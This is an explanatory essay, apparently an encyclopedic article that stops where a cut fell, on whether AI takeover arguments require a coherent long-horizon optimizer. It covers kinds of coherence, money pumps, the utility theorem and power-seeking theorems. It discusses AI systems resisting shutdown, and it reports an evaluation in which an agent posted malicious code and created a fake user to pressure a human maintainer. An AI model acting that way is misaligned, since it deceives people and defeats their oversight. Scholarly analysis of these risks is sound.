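# Whether AI takeover and decisive-advantage arguments require a coherent long-horizon optimizer

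## What takeover, decisive advantage and coherence mean

An AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which AI systems come to decide what happens on a large scale, and people can no longer stop or correct them. Philosophers and AI researchers have argued for more than a decade that this could happen, or that AI could give one government or company an unbeatable lead over everyone else. In the classic versions of the argument, a machine pursues one fixed goal consistently for years. Critics reply that real AI systems are inconsistent, short-sighted and easily swayed by context, so they would not pursue dominance. Defenders answer that the argument holds even if the machine is far from perfectly consistent. Both camps use the word "coherent", but often mean different things by it.

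### Takeover and decisive advantage

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led OpenAI's work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, opened his first Hinton Lecture in Toronto on 9 November 2026 (AI Safety Foundation, *AI alignment*, 2026) by defining a takeover. He meant "AI systems pursuing goals, and those systems call the shots", in the way that humans call the shots on Earth now (Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). He said that if he, someone in the audience or Donald Trump wanted to stop them, it would be as hopeless as one person trying to stop the US military. He rated the risk of this within three years as high, but his definition is useful whether or not one accepts that forecast.

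This definition is usefully loose because it specifies the outcome but not how it comes about. A single machine with a master plan would satisfy it, but so would thousands of separate systems that together ran armies, banks and power grids, if nobody could switch them off. The definition does require that the systems pursue goals. Without that requirement, it would also cover a world in which people lost control to automated institutions that had no aim of their own. That broader sense is better for asking whether goals are necessary at all.

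In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology or other resources large enough for its holder "to achieve complete world domination". According to *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of the book, Bostrom allows that the holder could be a human being, a government, an emulated brain (a software copy of a human brain) or a computer. How large the lead must be depends on the opposition. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* says that a technology sufficient for world domination in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may require much more than the power to destroy, since the holder might also have to be safe from every present and future attack. Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018) introduced the term "major strategic advantage"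 for a lesser advantage that is still enough to put human society at risk of catastrophe.

In recent policy writing, the holder of a decisive advantage is usually a country. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes the advantage as the ability to get one's way across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. The paper suggests that this would not be easy to reach, because the country would first have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could accept. A firm might also gain such an advantage in principle. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" on which the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI wins. The AI speeds up AI research, which widens the lead, and the leader uses that lead to develop weapons that no rival can counter. The paper quotes an Anthropic pitch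 deck which predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up, though this describes a commercial lead, which falls far short of world domination.

The dominance doctrine assumes that the winners control what they have built. If they do not, the advantage belongs to the AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises this objection to countries racing for such a lead, since an advanced system with its own goals might seize power. A government could hold and use a decisive advantage without any AI takeover, and a group of AI systems could take over even if none of them had a decisive advantage alone.

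### The argument as a chain

Writers have laid out the case for takeover in several ways. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses six premises, Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, uses three, and Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, sorts the material under four headings. Leaving out the dates and the economics, the common core is a chain of five links:

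1. Capable AI systems have goals.
2. Those goals reach far, and they differ from ours.
3. Power serves such goals.
4. The systems can plan and act over long periods.
5. They outmatch the opposition.

Grace lists the usual reasons to expect AI systems to have goals. A system that can take an objective and work out how to achieve it is economically valuable, training may produce such systems even if no one intends it, and some theoretical arguments suggest that a somewhat goal-directed system will become more so. Goal-directedness here means the degree to which a system's behaviour is best explained by its steering towards some outcome.

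A far-reaching goal concerns the state of the world well beyond the task at hand. It can differ from ours in at least two ways that Hadshar reviews. In specification gaming, a system learns the objective its designers wrote down, but that objective isn't the one they intended. For example, OpenAI rewarded an agent in a boat-racing game for hitting targets along the course, and it kept circling through the same targets and never finished the race. In goal misgeneralisation, the learned goal matches the intended one throughout training but diverges afterwards.

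The link from goals to power rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that many different final goals give reason to seek the same means, such as resources, survival and power. Planning and acting over long periods depends partly on skill. Carlsmith requires that a system make and carry out plans using a model of the world that represents fairly accurately what gaining and keeping power would do for it. An AI could outmatch the opposition without beating all of humanity in open conflict. Christiano said in another of the Toronto lectures that an AI could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals off against each other (Gibbs 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

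This route to takeover fails if any link fails. But the links don't all have to hold for a single AI system. Carlsmith counts the combined power-seeking of many systems, and when people use AI to gain a decisive advantage, the far-reaching goal may belong to those people rather than to the AI.

The older versions of the chain rely on the model of an ideal agent, a system with one fixed, consistent set of preferences that always picks the action with the highest expected value. The expected value of an action a is the sum of p(o | a) × u(o) over all outcomes o, where p(o | a) is the probability that a leads to o and u(o) is the value the agent places on o. No physical system can do this in general, because the computation is intractable. Grace therefore calls every real goal-directed thing, including people, a "pseudo-agent", and places them on a spectrum with the thermostat near one end.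 Carlsmith says explicitly that he is trying not to rely on models of this kind. The dispute is about whether the chain holds without them.

### How current AI agents are made and run

The AI systems now in use started out as text predictors, not goal-seekers. Developers first train a neural network on an enormous body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The resulting language model can continue almost any document. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An episode is the stretch of behaviour over which the model earns its score, and it may be a single answer or a long series of actions. The grader may be a program that checks code or mathematics, or it may draw on human opinion, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Christiano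 helped to invent this method, which *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes as training on people's ratings of a model's answers. Developers choose what to reward but don't write goals into the model, so any aims it ends up with are a by-product of training.

A trained language model takes in text and outputs text, and by itself retains nothing between calls. Engineers turn it into an agent by adding scaffolding, which is software that calls the model repeatedly and gives it memory, tools, plans and checks.

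Suppose a company puts an agent of this sort in charge of its purchasing for a year. The agent compares quotes, places orders, negotiates with suppliers and keeps two warehouses stocked, in Leeds and Lyon. It consists of a very large number of separate calls to one model, many of them running at the same time, linked by files of notes, a calendar and a database of orders. There are at least four ways to check whether this agent is coherent.

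### Four kinds of coherence

Preference consistency means that an agent's choices fit a single ranking of outcomes, without cycles or reversals. Suppose an agent picks courier A over courier B, B over C, and C over A, while prices, deadlines and everything else that matters stay the same. No ranking fits those choices, because A would have to rank above B, B above C, and C above A. The definition of the ideal agent includes this kind of coherence.

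Error consistency is the degree to which repeated runs on the same task fail in the same way. The warehouse needs 100 toner cartridges, and the company tests the agent by running the order ten times. In one version, all ten runs order 120. In another, five runs order 80 and five order 120. Every run misses by 20, so the mean squared error is 400 in both versions. In the first, the error is all bias, meaning every run misses in the same direction, and ten live orders would leave 200 surplus cartridges. In the second, it is all variance, and the misses cancel over ten orders. Someone who saw only the uniform orders of 120 might suspect that the agent was pursuing a goal, such as a volume discount, while the scattered orders look like unreliability.

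Persistence means keeping to the same aim through a long course of action, despite obstacles and distractions. Suppose an agent sets out in January to cut packaging costs by a tenth. One supplier refuses, another stops answering, and a manager floods the agent with urgent, unrelated requests. If it is still working on packaging costs in December, it has persistence. Agents already show something like this within single tasks. Field relays Christiano's account of a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site for sharing software, to complete a challenge. When the project's human maintainer stood in the way, the agent created a second agent that posed as a user of the product and argued that the request was reasonable. But this behaviour within one task is little evidence of whether the same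 model would keep to an aim from January to December.

Agreement across copies is the degree to which separate runs or copies of a model pursue the same aim in different contexts. For example, the copy that deals with Leeds may seek the lowest price, while the copy that deals with Lyon, after months of emails from an impatient warehouse manager, seeks the fastest delivery. Agreement differs from error consistency, which concerns repeated attempts at the same task. Copies that share an aim can still make quite different mistakes in pursuing it.

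None of the four guarantees the others. Each row below describes a purchasing agent that has exactly one of them.

| What the agent has | Choices between couriers | Mistakes in repeated orders | Packaging project | Leeds and Lyon copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference consistency | fit one ranking within each copy | scatter | fizzles out in March | different aims |
| Error consistency | go round in a circle | same every time | fizzles out in March | different aims |
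| Persistence | go round in a circle | scatter | continues to December | different aims |
| Agreement across copies | go round in a circle | scatter | fizzles out in March | same aim |

Dropping the project, as in the first row, need not mean the agent's preferences have changed. If the notes on packaging fall out of its memory, the agent may lose track of the work but still rank the outcomes exactly as before. Better scaffolding could fix that without any change to the model.

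Planning horizon, a separate property, is how far ahead a system considers the consequences of its actions. An agent that buys whatever is cheapest each week, in both warehouses, can pass all four tests with a horizon of seven days. It will never sign a three-year contract to get a discount, and it has no reason to care who runs purchasing next year. Another agent might weigh costs three years ahead every morning and arrive at a new plan each time. Grace notes that a utility function may concern only the near future, so even an ideal agent can be short-sighted. Planning horizon also differs from task horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

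### Which links need an ideal agent?

The objection that AI systems are incoherent can mean that they lack any of these properties, and each affects the argument differently. An agent with cyclical preferences might fail to take an opportunity to gain power even if it tends to bring about some goal, which would weaken the inference from having goals to gaining power. Poor persistence limits an agent's ability to act over long periods, unless scaffolding or a human supervisor compensates for it. Outmatching a government may require many copies working towards the same end, in which case agreement among the copies matters more than whether each one has consistent preferences. If a system's failures are entirely random, it is hard to attribute to it a goal that differs from ours, though it could still do a lot of damage by accident.

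Grace makes a point about goal-directedness that applies to all of these. A rock would not cause a disaster. If we suppose that a perfect maximiser would, then some amount of goal-directedness between the two is enough, and how much is an empirical question. The amount may well differ from link to link. For each link, we should therefore ask whether it needs an ideal agent and, if not, how much of each kind of coherence it can do without.

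## Whether capable systems must become coherent

One long-standing argument that capable AI systems will come to resemble ideal agents is based on the losses that inconsistent preferences can cause. Suppose a purchasing agent prefers courier A to courier B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay £1 to act on any of these preferences. It starts with a contract with A. A broker offers to replace A with C for £1, and the agent accepts. The agent then pays the broker £1 to replace C with B, and another £1 to replace B with A. It now has its original contract and is £3 poorer, and the broker can repeat the process.

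Philosophers call this a money pump. This simple version works only on an agent that considers each offer without anticipating later ones. An agent that foresaw all three offers would accept C and then stop, because the other two swaps would cost £2 and return it to A, which it likes less. Still, the example suggests why a competent system might not keep circular preferences for long.

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley traces the use of this idea in AI safety to a 2007 paper by the researcher Steve Omohundro. The usual argument has three steps:

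1. Unless an agent's choices fit the maximisation of expected utility, it is liable to pursue a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than some available alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So the choices of such systems will fit the maximisation of expected utility.

Writers then typically add that an agent of this kind will probably seek power and resist attempts to shut it down.

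### What the utility theorem proves

The mathematics behind step 1 usually comes from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences over lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. The theorem has four axioms:

- **Completeness:** for any lotteries X and Y, the agent prefers X, prefers Y or is indifferent between them.
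- **Transitivity:** if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance p of X (and otherwise Z) to the same chance p of Y (and otherwise Z), for any p between 0 and 1.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is good enough to beat Y, and another is bad enough to lose to it.

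An agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent likes X at least as much as Y exactly when Σ p(o | X) × u(o) ≥ Σ p(o | Y) × u(o), summing over the outcomes o.

Suppose the purchasing agent likes next-day delivery best and a lost parcel least, with three-day delivery in between. We can set the utility u at 1 for next-day delivery and 0 for a lost parcel. If the agent is indifferent between guaranteed three-day delivery and a gamble with a 90% chance of next-day delivery and a 10% chance of loss, then three-day delivery has a utility of 0.9. No such numbers exist for the agent with circular preferences, because no ranking fits its choices.

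The theorem does not involve brokers or losses, so inferring that a loss-avoiding system satisfies the axioms requires a separate money-pump argument for each axiom. Thornley stresses that these arguments rest on assumptions about how agents behave.

### Consistency without a goal

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that even if a system satisfies all four axioms, we still could not predict what it would do, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. This holds if we define utility over histories, meaning everything the agent has observed and done, instead of over results such as money or contracts. Let U(h, a) = 1 if a is the action the agent takes after history h, and 0 otherwise. The agent then scores the maximum at every step. A robot that only twitches maximises the function that gives 1 to each twitch. Even the victim of the money pump counts as consistent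 if we say that it values having C on Monday, B on Tuesday and A on Wednesday, and considers £3 a fair price for the sequence.

AI Impacts, in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, accepts that coherence is compatible with any behaviour and does not logically require goal-directedness. One can reply that nobody is worried about a robot that only twitches, and that a system that cares about results in the world would lose by its own standards if it traded in circles. Consistency does make a system more effective at pursuing a goal it already has, but this reply assumes the goal, which needs separate support.

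Reinforcement learning that scores final results will penalize an agent that trades in circles and ends up poorer, even if we can describe preferences over histories that would justify those trades. This is a good reason to expect training to produce some orientation towards results. The argument depends on what developers choose to score and over how long a period, and the theorem adds little to it.

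### Avoiding exploitation with incomplete preferences

Thornley objects to step 1 itself, concentrating on completeness. An agent can violate completeness even though it has to do something when faced with two options, because it can choose arbitrarily between them without being indifferent. If it were indifferent, a slight improvement to either option would settle the choice. Someone indifferent between two pots of $10, for example, will take whichever pot gains an extra dollar. But a person who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent that has one violates completeness. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves conceded that allowing for such cases "may even in a way be more realistic", in a passage that Karni and Vierø use as the epigraph to their paper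 on incomplete preferences.

An agent with preferential gaps can also be money-pumped. For example, an agent owns the egg and has no preference between the egg and the album, or between the album and the egg minus a dollar. It may therefore swap the egg for the album and then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, which leaves it a dollar poorer.

Thornley's remedy is for the agent never to choose an option it likes strictly less than one it has already turned down. When the agent swaps the egg for the album, it turns down the egg. It likes the egg minus a dollar strictly less than the egg, so it refuses the second swap and keeps the album. Refusing doesn't go against any of its preferences, because it never preferred the egg minus a dollar to the album.

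The rule never forces an agent to take an option it likes less than another on offer, provided the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows the trades in advance and can reason backwards from them. Suppose the agent has turned down A and now faces B and C. The rule forbids B because B is worse than A, but the agent prefers B to C. By transitivity, C is also worse than A, so everything on offer is worse than what the agent gave up. Reasoning backwards from the known trades would have kept the agent out of this position. The proof does not cover the agent with circular preferences. But Thornley points out that the money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity in a 2022 book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson all assume completeness, so they do not work against an agent with preferential gaps.

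This is a strong objection to treating step 1 as proved, but it offers much less reassurance about takeover, because an agent that cannot rank the egg against the album may still prefer either of them to being switched off.

### A pressure instead of a proof

Step 2 also has problems. The philosopher Adam Bales doubts that developers or competition would remove every exploitable preference from an AI system, because the benefit is smaller than it seems. A money pump does damage only if somebody knows the system's preferences, has the right things to trade and wants to exploit the system. Someone that determined can usually do so more easily by lying, making threats or knowing more about the market, and consistent preferences don't protect against any of these. Removing inconsistencies also takes effort that developers could put into other improvements, such as the system's financial judgement.

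A company board can have incoherent preferences. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, while Bob ranks them X, Y, Z and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. By two votes to one, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Boards in competitive markets still vote, presumably because this rarely does them much harm or because voting has other advantages. Boards are an imperfect analogy for AI systems, though, because they aren't trained through millions of scored attempts. Bales ends with a modest version of the original claim, that concern about exploitation will push AI systems towards expected-utility maximisation, mostly in situations that they meet often and in which someone might really exploit them.

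Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a similar conclusion against Shah. A system that has goals only weakly, with flickering and conflicting urges toward different results, would get more of what it cares about by resolving those conflicts, so it has some reason to pursue its goals more consistently. In the discussion that followed, Shah largely agreed with this version. Neither thought that this force toward consistency would give goals to a system that had none, and Grace left open how strong it is in systems that already have some.

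The force toward coherence may also fail to make an agent more coherent. Grace later described an agent that likes apples more than bananas, bananas exactly as much as oranges, oranges more than pears, and pears more than apples. The agent notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value the two equally. Now it likes apples more than bananas, bananas more than oranges, oranges exactly as much as pears, and pears more than apples, so its preferences are still circular. Grace guesses that failed repairs like this are rarer than successful ones, though she says she doesn't know. Some systems might never attempt a repair. She imagines one built from a huge number of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north", that tidies a house reliably but has no reflex that would lead it to reconsider its preferences.

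### The argument from long tasks

Nate Soares's argument that capable systems will be goal-directed doesn't rely on a theorem. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction by default. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), he argues that long tasks in the real world involve repeated surprises. A system that switched to a new target at every obstacle would rarely finish, so one that does finish must keep returning to the same target. Soares says that such a system "wants" the target in a behaviourist sense, which implies nothing about feelings or inner workings. We wouldn't normally say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in.

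At the time, AI systems were poor at long tasks and showed little sign of wanting anything. Soares saw these as more or less the same fact and expected them to change together. The agent that posted malicious code on GitHub, then invented a user to argue with the maintainer who was blocking it, fits that expectation rather well.

MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) makes the stronger claim that solving problems over a long time horizon is "essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behavior". On this account, the system needs both the skill to anticipate and get around obstacles and a disposition to keep going. The paper's example is the chess program Stockfish, which keeps trying to win whatever its opponent plays and immediately finds another plan if one fails.

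But the argument leaves out that Stockfish's persistence lasts for only one game. It plays relentlessly for White in one game and for Black in the next, with no wider goal that the games serve. MIRI could answer that Stockfish has no model of anything beyond the board, whereas a system able to run a factory would have to understand the world, including the people who might switch it off. That difference affects what the system could do, but it doesn't show that the system would keep the same goal from one job to the next.

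*Two Tales of AI Takeover*, a sceptical essay, distinguishes internal coherence from behavioural flexibility. A system is internally coherent in a given context if we predict its behaviour better by treating its parts as working together towards some result. It is behaviourally flexible if it can get round obstacles to that result. A language model can have both properties when it helps a user with a prompt. However, a system could be extremely good at getting round obstacles while its aims changed from one context to another. The takeover stories that the essay examines also require preferences about outcomes that form within the system, hold across contexts and extend beyond the current episode.

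To complete a year-long packaging project, the purchasing agent has to keep pursuing that aim until December. It doesn't have to pursue it in January, when a manager assigns it to office furniture, and its copies in Leeds and Lyon don't have to share an aim. So the argument from long tasks shows that an aim must persist for as long as the task lasts, but not that the agent must have a single lasting goal. A year of persistence is still enough to cause trouble, because an agent that is good at removing obstacles may treat a person who tries to stop it in June as an obstacle.

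Soares's second claim, which the classic takeover story needs, is that a system can learn to pursue a different target from the one its developers trained it on. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans ended up wanting good meals and friends who admire them, and then invented birth control. If AI systems similarly finish their tasks because of a mix of their own aims, those aims might well persist after the tasks are done. Soares says he offers even less argument for this claim than for his first. A review below his post adds that a system might want both to finish its task and to act with integrity, and that the desire for integrity could prevail when the two conflict.

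The link between long tasks and wanting may also be looser than Soares thinks. In a reply to the post, Christiano agreed that more powerful systems are more likely to want things in the behaviourist sense but thought Soares had overstated the connection. One of Soares's examples of a hard long task was writing a series of books with lots of foreshadowing. Christiano answered that a writer can decide what will happen, note it down, and then write the story with hints of that event, which would put much of the persistence in the notes.

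Researchers can also study persistence as an ordinary skill. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) describes simple generated tests for abilities such as persistence, dexterity and adaptability, which its authors suspect underlie success on long tasks. Agents' scores on one adaptability test, based on developmental psychology, correlated at r = 0.95 with their scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs. The results are preliminary, and general ability might explain much of the correlation. The tests also measure how well agents do the work they are given, and an agent with no aims of its own could score just as highly.

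### Forces of unknown strength

Grace raised an objection in 2022 that applies to all of these arguments. Losses from inconsistency, training that rewards results, and customers who want long jobs done may each push AI systems towards goal-directedness, but each pressure has a finite strength, and nobody knows how much goal-directedness would be enough for disaster. Unless we can roughly estimate both the strength of these pressures and the level of goal-directedness needed, knowing their direction doesn't tell us whether or when systems will reach that level.

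Some incentives favor less agentic systems. If systems close to ideal agents are hard to use without great destruction, somewhat weaker versions should cause smaller, more frequent problems for the people who buy them. Employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways, and Grace thinks buyers of AI may settle for a moderate degree of agency for similar reasons. She expects that degree to be higher than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on people other than the buyer.

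Grace thought the economy might mainly demand systems like GPT or the image generator DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about. According to MIRI, however, the leading companies in 2025 were explicitly trying to make their models goal-oriented, so the pressure to build goal-directed systems looks stronger than in Grace's scenario. How goal-directed a system must be for takeover arguments to apply is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on how consistent an agent has to be before its goals give it reason to seek power.

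## How much rationality the step from goals to power needs

Money, information and continued existence help with almost any goal. Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom in a 2012 paper, that AI systems with very different final goals would therefore seek many of the same things. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips will make fewer of them if its owners switch it off or change its goal, so it has reason to prevent both. More raw material, better information and greater intelligence would also help it. A machine whose goal is to save whales would have much the same reasons. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, suggests that many or all of these means are forms of power, which he understands as the ability to influence what happens.

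Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims in Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence. The first is that certain means would make a wide range of goals more likely to be achieved. This claim is about goals and the world, and requires nothing of the agent. The second is that many intelligent agents will pursue those means, which requires agents to respond to what is useful. An argument for AI takeover also has to show that they would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad says that money would serve many of his own goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

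### The fork

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized the claim about pursuit in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. A small example shows the core of their argument. An agent reaches a fork in a corridor. The left branch leads to one final outcome, and the right branch leads to a hall from which the agent can reach any of three others. Suppose a reward function assigns each outcome a number drawn independently from the same distribution, with no ties. Each outcome then has a 1/4 chance of being the best. Three of the four are on the right, so an optimal agent turns right with probability 3/4, even though nobody gave it a preference for going right or for having choices.

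The argument also works without random draws. Suppose one outcome is on the left and three are on the right. Of the 24 ways to assign four different numbers to them, six put the largest number on the left and 18 put it on the right. Whenever left is best, swapping its number with any of the three on the right makes right best. Turner and colleagues used swaps like these to prove that at least as many assignments favour the larger set as favour the smaller one, and conjectured that the advantage grows with the size of the set. A later paper proved this, showing that if the right branch contains n copies of what the left offers, right does at least as well as left in at least n/(n + 1) of the assignments.

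Their measure of power is the average, over many reward functions, of how well an agent could do from a given position:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\*(s, γ) is the highest total reward the agent can collect starting from state s, when a reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its value. R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the agent can no longer affect. E averages over reward functions, and the factor in front keeps the total finite as γ approaches 1. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that has committed to the left has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. In the hall on the right, its power is 3/4, the average of the largest of three draws.

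Shutdown resembles the left branch because it is a single state with no way out. Turner and colleagues concluded that, for most reward functions, agents that maximise their average reward over the long run would avoid being switched off. In the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions favour dodging the ghost, even those unrelated to the game's score, because a dead player can't reach any other state.

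The planning horizon matters. Suppose the entrance to each branch carries its own reward, drawn in the same way, and the agent cares only about its next step (γ = 0). It then compares just the two entrances, so it turns right only half the time.

### What replaces optimality

Real AI systems aren't optimal, so a critic could accept all of this and deny that it applies to them. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, answered that optimality was never the property that mattered. They examined a range of ways of choosing, some of them plainly irrational. At the fork, averaged over all 24 assignments of values, these work out as follows:

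| How the agent chooses | How often it turns right |
|---|---|
| Heads for the outcome with the highest value | 3/4 |
| Heads for the outcome with the lowest value | 3/4 |
| Heads for a random outcome among those above a threshold | 3/4 |
| Favours better outcomes, but sometimes heads for worse ones | 3/4 |
| Heads for a random outcome, whatever its value | 3/4 |
| Flips a coin at the fork | 1/2 |
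| Always turns left | 0 |

The rules that give 3/4 all treat the outcomes symmetrically. Their choices can depend on an outcome's value but not on which outcome it is, so if two outcomes swap values, they also swap their chances of being chosen. Averaged over all the assignments of values, each outcome therefore has a 1/4 chance, and three of the four lie to the right. The coin-flipper chooses which way to turn instead of choosing a destination. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a randomly chosen destination.

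Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with a property they call retargetability. A decision procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if changing its settings, for instance by swapping the values of two outcomes, redirects it from the first set to the second. The agent must select among final outcomes and be able to reach them. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an older learning algorithm called DQN never found its way out of the first room, so placing a reward outside that room could not get it to leave. Go-Explore, which explores much better, is probably far more retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli speculated that more impressive training methods will generally be more retargetable. In 2022 they attributed the lack of danger from trained agents to a lack of skill, which is less reassuring now that agents are much more skilled.

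The step from goals to power doesn't require consistent preferences. An agent with circular preferences also turns right three times in four on average, provided that its way of choosing a destination doesn't favour any outcome in advance. Some persistence is necessary, because an agent that chose a new destination at every step might never arrive anywhere, but it only has to last from the fork to the destination.

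The theorem shows less about motivation than its title suggests. The agent that picks a destination at random "tends to seek power" in the theorem's sense, even though it has no preference among outcomes. It therefore has no reason to give anything up to keep the right branch open. An agent will sacrifice something to defend its options only if it cares which outcome it gets and acts on that preference.

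Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, approach the same question without theorems. They consider an AI that maximises nothing overall and whose behaviour comes from many competing habits, each triggered by a particular context. The AI may still be able to plan, since a neural network can learn to plan internally, and a planner can see that power would be useful. Even if the AI cannot plan, they argue, training selects useful habits, and some of these may involve gaining power.

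The argument from planning is the better of the two. Training can reinforce a habit only if the behaviour has occurred and been rewarded. Acquiring extra permissions on a computer might meet that condition, but no system has had repeated practice at taking over a country. A system acting from habit could combine small, familiar grabs for power in a harmful way, but a takeover by new means would almost certainly require some planning.

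### What the theorems leave open

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argued that the leading theorems face five challenges, and his 2026 paper presses three against Turner and colleagues. One is that avoiding shutdown differs from disempowering humanity. An agent bent on taking over would resist being switched off, but so might an agent with no such aim. Turner and colleagues do suggest that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but only as a conjecture.

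Second, he challenges the counting of outcomes. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it might count sheep. At the fork, this is like splitting the left outcome into thirty variants, which makes 33 outcomes in total. By the same reasoning, the agent now turns left ten times in eleven. Either designers can make AI safe by adding more harmless states, or a sensible agent would regard the variants as much the same, in which case counting states was never a good guide to its choices.

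This is a serious problem for the figure of three in four, which depends on how finely we divide up the outcomes. It matters less where one branch offers everything the other does and more. Tarsney builds his account on such cases, representing a position by the set of lotteries over outcomes that the agent could bring about from it. If one set contains everything in the other and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose the larger set. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it and would accept some risk to get it. Survival usually fits this pattern, because a surviving agent can still choose to do nothing, which is all a dead one can do. Tarsney assumes agents that maximise expected utility, although he doubts the money-pump arguments for expecting such agents.

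Most real choices involve tradeoffs, and then there may be no fact about which option offers more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In position A, an agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In position B, it can raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0 does better in A, with an expected value of 1 against 5/6 in B. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 does better in B, with 1/2 against 1/3 in A. So we can't predict which position an agent will prefer without knowing something about its goals. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts behaviour best when near-absolute power is within reach, because almost any goal benefits from that. It may be little help in predicting what agents do in a world like ours, where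 nobody can hope for such power and seeking it is risky.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but doubts that power is among them. Thorstad reports that Gallow's formal work finds that superintelligent agents may favour keeping their options open. But disempowering humans could close options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Gallow also warns against making the thesis true by definition. If "power" just means the ability to pursue your ends without giving anything up, then power is obviously useful, but this doesn't show that armies or money are. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that he mostly analyses single decisions, whereas the dangerous cases are likely to involve a sequence of them.

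Thorstad's third challenge is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. If the outcome it values most lies to the left, the 18 assignments that favour the right don't affect its choice. They matter only as evidence about which values training is likely to produce. Most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but we don't conclude that a car from the factory won't start, a comparison Joe Carlsmith credits to the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Turner and colleagues grant that designers try to choose good reward functions, but add that ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find. Turner has also argued that trained systems don't end up optimising reward. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as a cost at all as an open empirical question. The theorems therefore make power-seeking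 a reasonable default guess when we know nothing about an agent's goals, but we usually know something about them.

### Goals with an end

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish open-ended goals, such as "maximise pleasure", from closed-ended ones, such as "have fun tonight". An open-ended goal has no limit in time or space, so more power would nearly always help to further it. Power that takes ten years to gain is of little use to someone who wants to have fun tonight.

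Bostrom argued that even a modest goal could motivate a takeover. An AI whose task is to make at least one paperclip might seize the world to keep checking that the paperclip exists. This works only if attempting a takeover carries almost no risk. Suppose the AI is already 99.9% sure that its paperclip exists. Controlling the world could raise that by at most 0.1 percentage points, so a 1% risk that people will respond by switching off the AI and destroying the paperclip is ten times as large as the greatest possible gain.

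The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin has raised the related objection that extreme power often serves a goal no better than moderate power does, and that pursuing it has drawbacks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that a sufficiently superior AI would find disempowering humanity easy, so the drawbacks would be small. They also point out that an agent able to do many things at once can seek power while also pursuing its goal more directly. Their answer is plausible for a vastly superior AI with an open-ended goal, but much weaker if either condition is not met.

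### Carlsmith's prerequisites

Since his 2021 report, Carlsmith has described in more detail what an AI would need in order to rationally choose to attempt a takeover.

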